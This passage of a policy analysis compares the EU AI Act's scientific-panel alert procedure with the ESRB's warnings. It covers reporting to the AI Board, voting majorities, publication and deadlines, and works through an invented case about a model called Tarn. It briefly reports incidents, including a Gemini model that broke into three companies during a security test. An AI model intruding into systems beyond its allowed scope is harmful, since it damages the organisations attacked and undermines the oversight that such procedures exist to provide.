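The AI Office informs the AI Board about an alert only when it is about to take a measure. If the Board received a copy of every alert and the decision on it, someone outside the Commission would also know about the alerts that led to no measure.

The AI Board meets too rarely for its meetings to serve this purpose. According to Uuk, it met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet again in early March. The AI Office could receive an alert the day after one meeting and close it about three months before the next. From March, the AI Board will have an elected chair with a two-year term, who could receive the copies and decide when to inform the other members.

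The AI Board might judge more strictly than the Council does in the ESRB's procedure, because its members would be judging the Commission rather than one another. A government might be less strict if the AI company concerned is based in its country, and it might also be tempted to warn the company. The ESRB can require a confidentiality agreement when it sends out secret documents, and the AI Office would need a similar safeguard.

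Parliament is less tied to national governments and can question the Commission in public, but a public hearing is a poor place to discuss trade secrets. The ESRB's Chair holds closed discussions with the leaders of Parliament's economic affairs committee, and the AI Office could do the same with the committees responsible for AI.

The Commission could amend the implementing regulation to require that copies be sent to the AI Board. The regulation already requires the AI Office to report regularly to the Board on the panel's requests for company information. The Commission could also send copies to Parliament voluntarily. If Parliament wanted a secure right to them, that right should be in the AI Act.

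#### The experts' right to judge the explanation

Under Article 17(2) of the ESRB regulation, the ESRB decides whether an addressee's justification is adequate. If the panel had the same right, the AI Office would find it harder to justify a refusal with a standard paragraph. The AI Board would also know which refusals the experts disputed.

The panel would in one way be a better judge than the ESRB, because its experts do not belong to the office they would be grading, while the ESRB's assessors grade authorities much like the ones they work for. But the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf, and a member who had done so might later have to judge a decision based on their own evaluation. The procedure could exclude such members from the vote, much as the ESRB bars assessors from grading their own institution.

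The experts may also know less than the AI Office. If the decision depended on confidential test results, most of the panel could not check it. A rapporteur and two contributors could read the evidence and advise the others, but a member who disagreed with them would have little evidence to argue from. Another vote would also add to the experts' unpaid work.

The panel could vote on what it thinks of an explanation without any new law. If it expressed its view as an ordinary opinion, the secretariat might have to publish it, except for confidential details, though it is debatable whether the rule on publishing opinions covers comments on a closed alert. The Commission would have to amend the implementing regulation to oblige the AI Office to consider the panel's view.

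#### A higher majority for publication

The ESRB's General Board can adopt a confidential warning by a simple majority but needs two-thirds of the votes cast to publish it. Under a similar rule, the panel could raise a concern confidentially but would need wider support to publish it. The possibility of publication might also encourage the AI Office to take a confidential alert seriously.

If the panel copied the ESRB's formula exactly, it could publish an alert with fewer votes than it needs to adopt one. The ESRB bases its majorities on the members who take part, while the panel must count all its members when it votes on an alert. On a panel of 60, adopting an alert takes 31 votes. A quorum of two-thirds would be 40 members, and two-thirds of their votes is 27, which would be enough to publish. Requiring two-thirds of all members, or 40 votes, for publication would avoid this.

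The Commission could also lower the threshold for confidential alerts. Under the ESRB's rule, 21 votes would be enough if 40 members took part. The present majority is required because an alert could harm the provider, and that possible harm is smaller if the alert stays confidential. But the AI Office might take an alert less seriously if only about a third of the panel had supported it.

Publishing an alert can do lasting harm if the suspicion is wrong, because customers may leave before the company can clear its name. It can also do harm if the suspicion is right. For example, criminals could learn from an alert which model would help them attack computer networks. Some alerts should therefore stay secret however large the majority for publishing them, at least until the company has dealt with the problem.

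A publication procedure would need an amendment to the implementing regulation, as would a lower threshold for alerts.

#### The right to publish a reply

The ESRB must inform addressees before it publishes a warning or recommendation, and they have the right to publish their views in response. The AI Office hardly needs such a right, because the Commission can publish a statement at any time. The company that made the model would not be the addressee, but it has more to lose from a public alert.

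A company can already post a reply on its own website, but a formal rule would give it advance notice and a place for its reply next to the alert. This would delay the alert only briefly, but notice could allow a company to delete evidence or release a misleading statement first. The AI Office should therefore be able to secure the evidence before it gives notice.

The Commission could add this rule when it created a procedure for publishing alerts. Without such a procedure, it would have almost no use.

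#### More than one addressee

The ESRB addressed its 2025 stablecoin recommendation to the Commission, two European authorities and national supervisors because each controlled part of the response. The panel's alerts, by contrast, all go to the AI Office.

Other authorities might sometimes be able to help. If a model made it easier to attack hospital computers, national cybersecurity agencies could warn hospitals while the AI Office questioned the company. Sending the alert to a second addressee outside the Commission would also prevent the AI Office from ending the matter alone.

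But most of these authorities have no power over the model itself, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If several bodies receive an alert, each may also assume another is dealing with it. The ESRB reduces this problem by assigning each part of a recommendation to a named addressee. The panel would have to do the same, and its members may know a lot about AI but not which national authority is responsible for what.

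Article 90 provides for alerts only to the AI Office, so adding formal addressees would require amending the AI Act. Letting the AI Office forward relevant parts of an alert would be simpler and have much of the same benefit, but only when the Office chose to forward them.

#### Separate warnings and recommendations

The panel has only one kind of alert, which resembles an ESRB warning because it does not have to include a remedy.

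Separate instruments could help with risks that extend beyond one model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can respond to an incident by saying they have shut down the model and switched to another. An alert about the old model might then prompt no further action. A general warning could address the practice behind the incident, such as testing a model's hacking skills on a computer with internet access.

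A recommendation could also propose a solution. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including restrictions on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. The panel's technical knowledge would be useful here, but the AI Office would have to judge whether the law allowed a particular measure.

If AI alerts were split into warnings and recommendations, as in the ESRB's system, the danger is that the AI Office would have to answer only the recommendations. The panel might know that a model was dangerous well before it knew what to do about it, and the AI Office could ignore a warning at that stage as easily as it can ignore an alert now. It may therefore be better to keep a single kind of alert, let the panel propose a remedy when it has one, and require an answer in either case.

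Including a proposed remedy in an alert would need little new law, because the present rules already leave room for one. Creating a formal recommendation with its own legal effects would probably require amending the AI Act.

### What limits the transfer

#### The experts cannot carry out their own advice

Many members of the ESRB's General Board can carry out its recommendations through the authorities they run. The scientific panel's outside experts have no comparable power over AI companies.

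The panel therefore needs an answer more than the ESRB does, because an outside expert may have no other way to learn what happened to an alert. A governor can often find out from colleagues why an authority has not acted.

The ESRB's high compliance rates are a poor guide to how often alerts would be followed. Unlike many ESRB members, the panel's experts would not have to apply what they proposed, so they might ask for more and be refused more often. A higher refusal rate would not necessarily mean that the duty to explain was working badly.

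#### An alert concerns one company

ESRB warnings and recommendations go to public bodies, which have to tolerate some public criticism. An AI alert goes to a public body too, but it usually accuses a private company of selling something dangerous. The company may have trade secrets to protect and competitors who could benefit from the accusation.

This weakens publicity, one of the ESRB's main sources of influence. The ESRB can publish a summary of how well governments have followed its mortgage advice without revealing any bank's secrets, but a useful explanation of why the AI Office closed an alert might have to describe one product's test results. Sending confidential copies to the AI Board would partly make up for this, but it would put less pressure on the AI Office than a public report.

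#### AI risks may move faster than the ESRB

The ESRB's General Board normally meets four times a year, and its addressees often have many months to reply. Deadlines in the stablecoin recommendation ranged from about three months to more than two years after its adoption.

AI incidents can follow one another much more quickly. The OpenAI incident involving RubyGems happened in May 2026, and other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic followed. Soares reported that on 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test. An ESRB addressee given a six-month deadline in May might still have been preparing its first answer then.

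The two-week limit for handling alerts is therefore better suited to AI than the ESRB's reply cycle. The panel could still use the ESRB's written procedure, under which members normally have at least five working days to consider a decision. Copying the long deadlines would be less useful, as would waiting for the next meeting to vote on whether an explanation was adequate.

### An invented case

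A hypothetical company, Tarn, trains a model with 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations. This is 60% of the threshold above which the law presumes a model is in the systemic-risk class, so Tarn does not notify the Commission. After the model's release, university researchers publish tests in which it breaks into simulated company networks about as often as models in the class do.

Four members of the scientific panel draft an alert arguing that the Commission should designate the model as one with systemic risk because its capabilities are equivalent to those of larger models. They work on their own initiative without a rapporteur, so they cannot ask for Tarn's internal test results. In a written vote, 33 of the 60 members support the alert, two more than it needs to pass, while 9 oppose it and 18 do not vote.

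#### Under the present rules

The alert reaches the AI Office on day 0. On day 13, the AI Office asks for the researchers' detailed results. A panel member takes ten days to obtain them, so the alert becomes complete on day 23 and the two-week deadline moves to day 37.

On that day, the AI Office closes the alert without giving reasons, and it does not have to tell the AI Board. The panel can submit a new alert, but it has to guess what was wrong with the old one.

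#### With the copied features

Suppose the chair of the AI Board receives a copy of every alert. The AI Office can request more information only once, within the first seven days, and the request pauses the deadline instead of restarting it. If the AI Office closes an alert, it must give written reasons. The panel then has two weeks to judge those reasons and can find them inadequate with 31 votes.

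The invented rules also give the AI Office two weeks to answer an adverse finding. This goes beyond the ESRB's rules, which do not require an addressee to respond again.

| Day | Present rules | With the copied features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI Office receives the alert | The AI Office and the chair of the AI Board receive the alert |
| 7 | | The AI Office asks for more information |
| 13 | The AI Office asks for more information | |
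| 17 | | The panel supplies it, and the deadline resumes with seven days left |
| 23 | The panel supplies it, and the two weeks begin | |
| 24 | | The AI Office closes the alert because the model is below the compute threshold |
| 37 | The AI Office closes the alert without reasons | |
| 38 | | The panel finds the reasons inadequate by 34 votes |
| 52 | | The AI Office must act or give a better explanation |

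The reason given on day 24 is bad, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Under the present rules, the AI Office could make the same mistake without the panel knowing. Here, 34 members identify the mistake, and the chair of the AI Board learns about it from their finding.

By day 52, the AI Office might send Tarn its first questions. It might also give a much better reason for closing the alert, such as its own staff being unable to reproduce the researchers' results. Even then, the duty to explain would have been useful, because the panel would know which evidence to examine next.

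Some members also want to publish the alert. The vote is 36 in favor and 12 against, with 12 members not voting. Under the ESRB's formula, publication needs two-thirds of the votes cast, or 32 of 48, so the alert would be published. If publication needed two-thirds of the whole panel, or 40 votes, the alert would stay confidential.

#### With an automatic request for information

The copied features make the process more open, but Tarn may not receive a question until day 52. If Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act to require an information request within five days of every alert, Tarn would receive its first questions by day 5. The AI Office could then judge the alert using Tarn's own test results.

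Tarn would have to answer even if the university's tests turned out to be flawed, which could burden a small company. But it would face no restrictions on its model while the AI Office considered the answers. An automatic request is therefore much easier to defend than automatic classification.

It would not replace the duty to give reasons, because the AI Office could still read Tarn's answers and close the case without telling the 33 experts who had supported the alert what it had learned.
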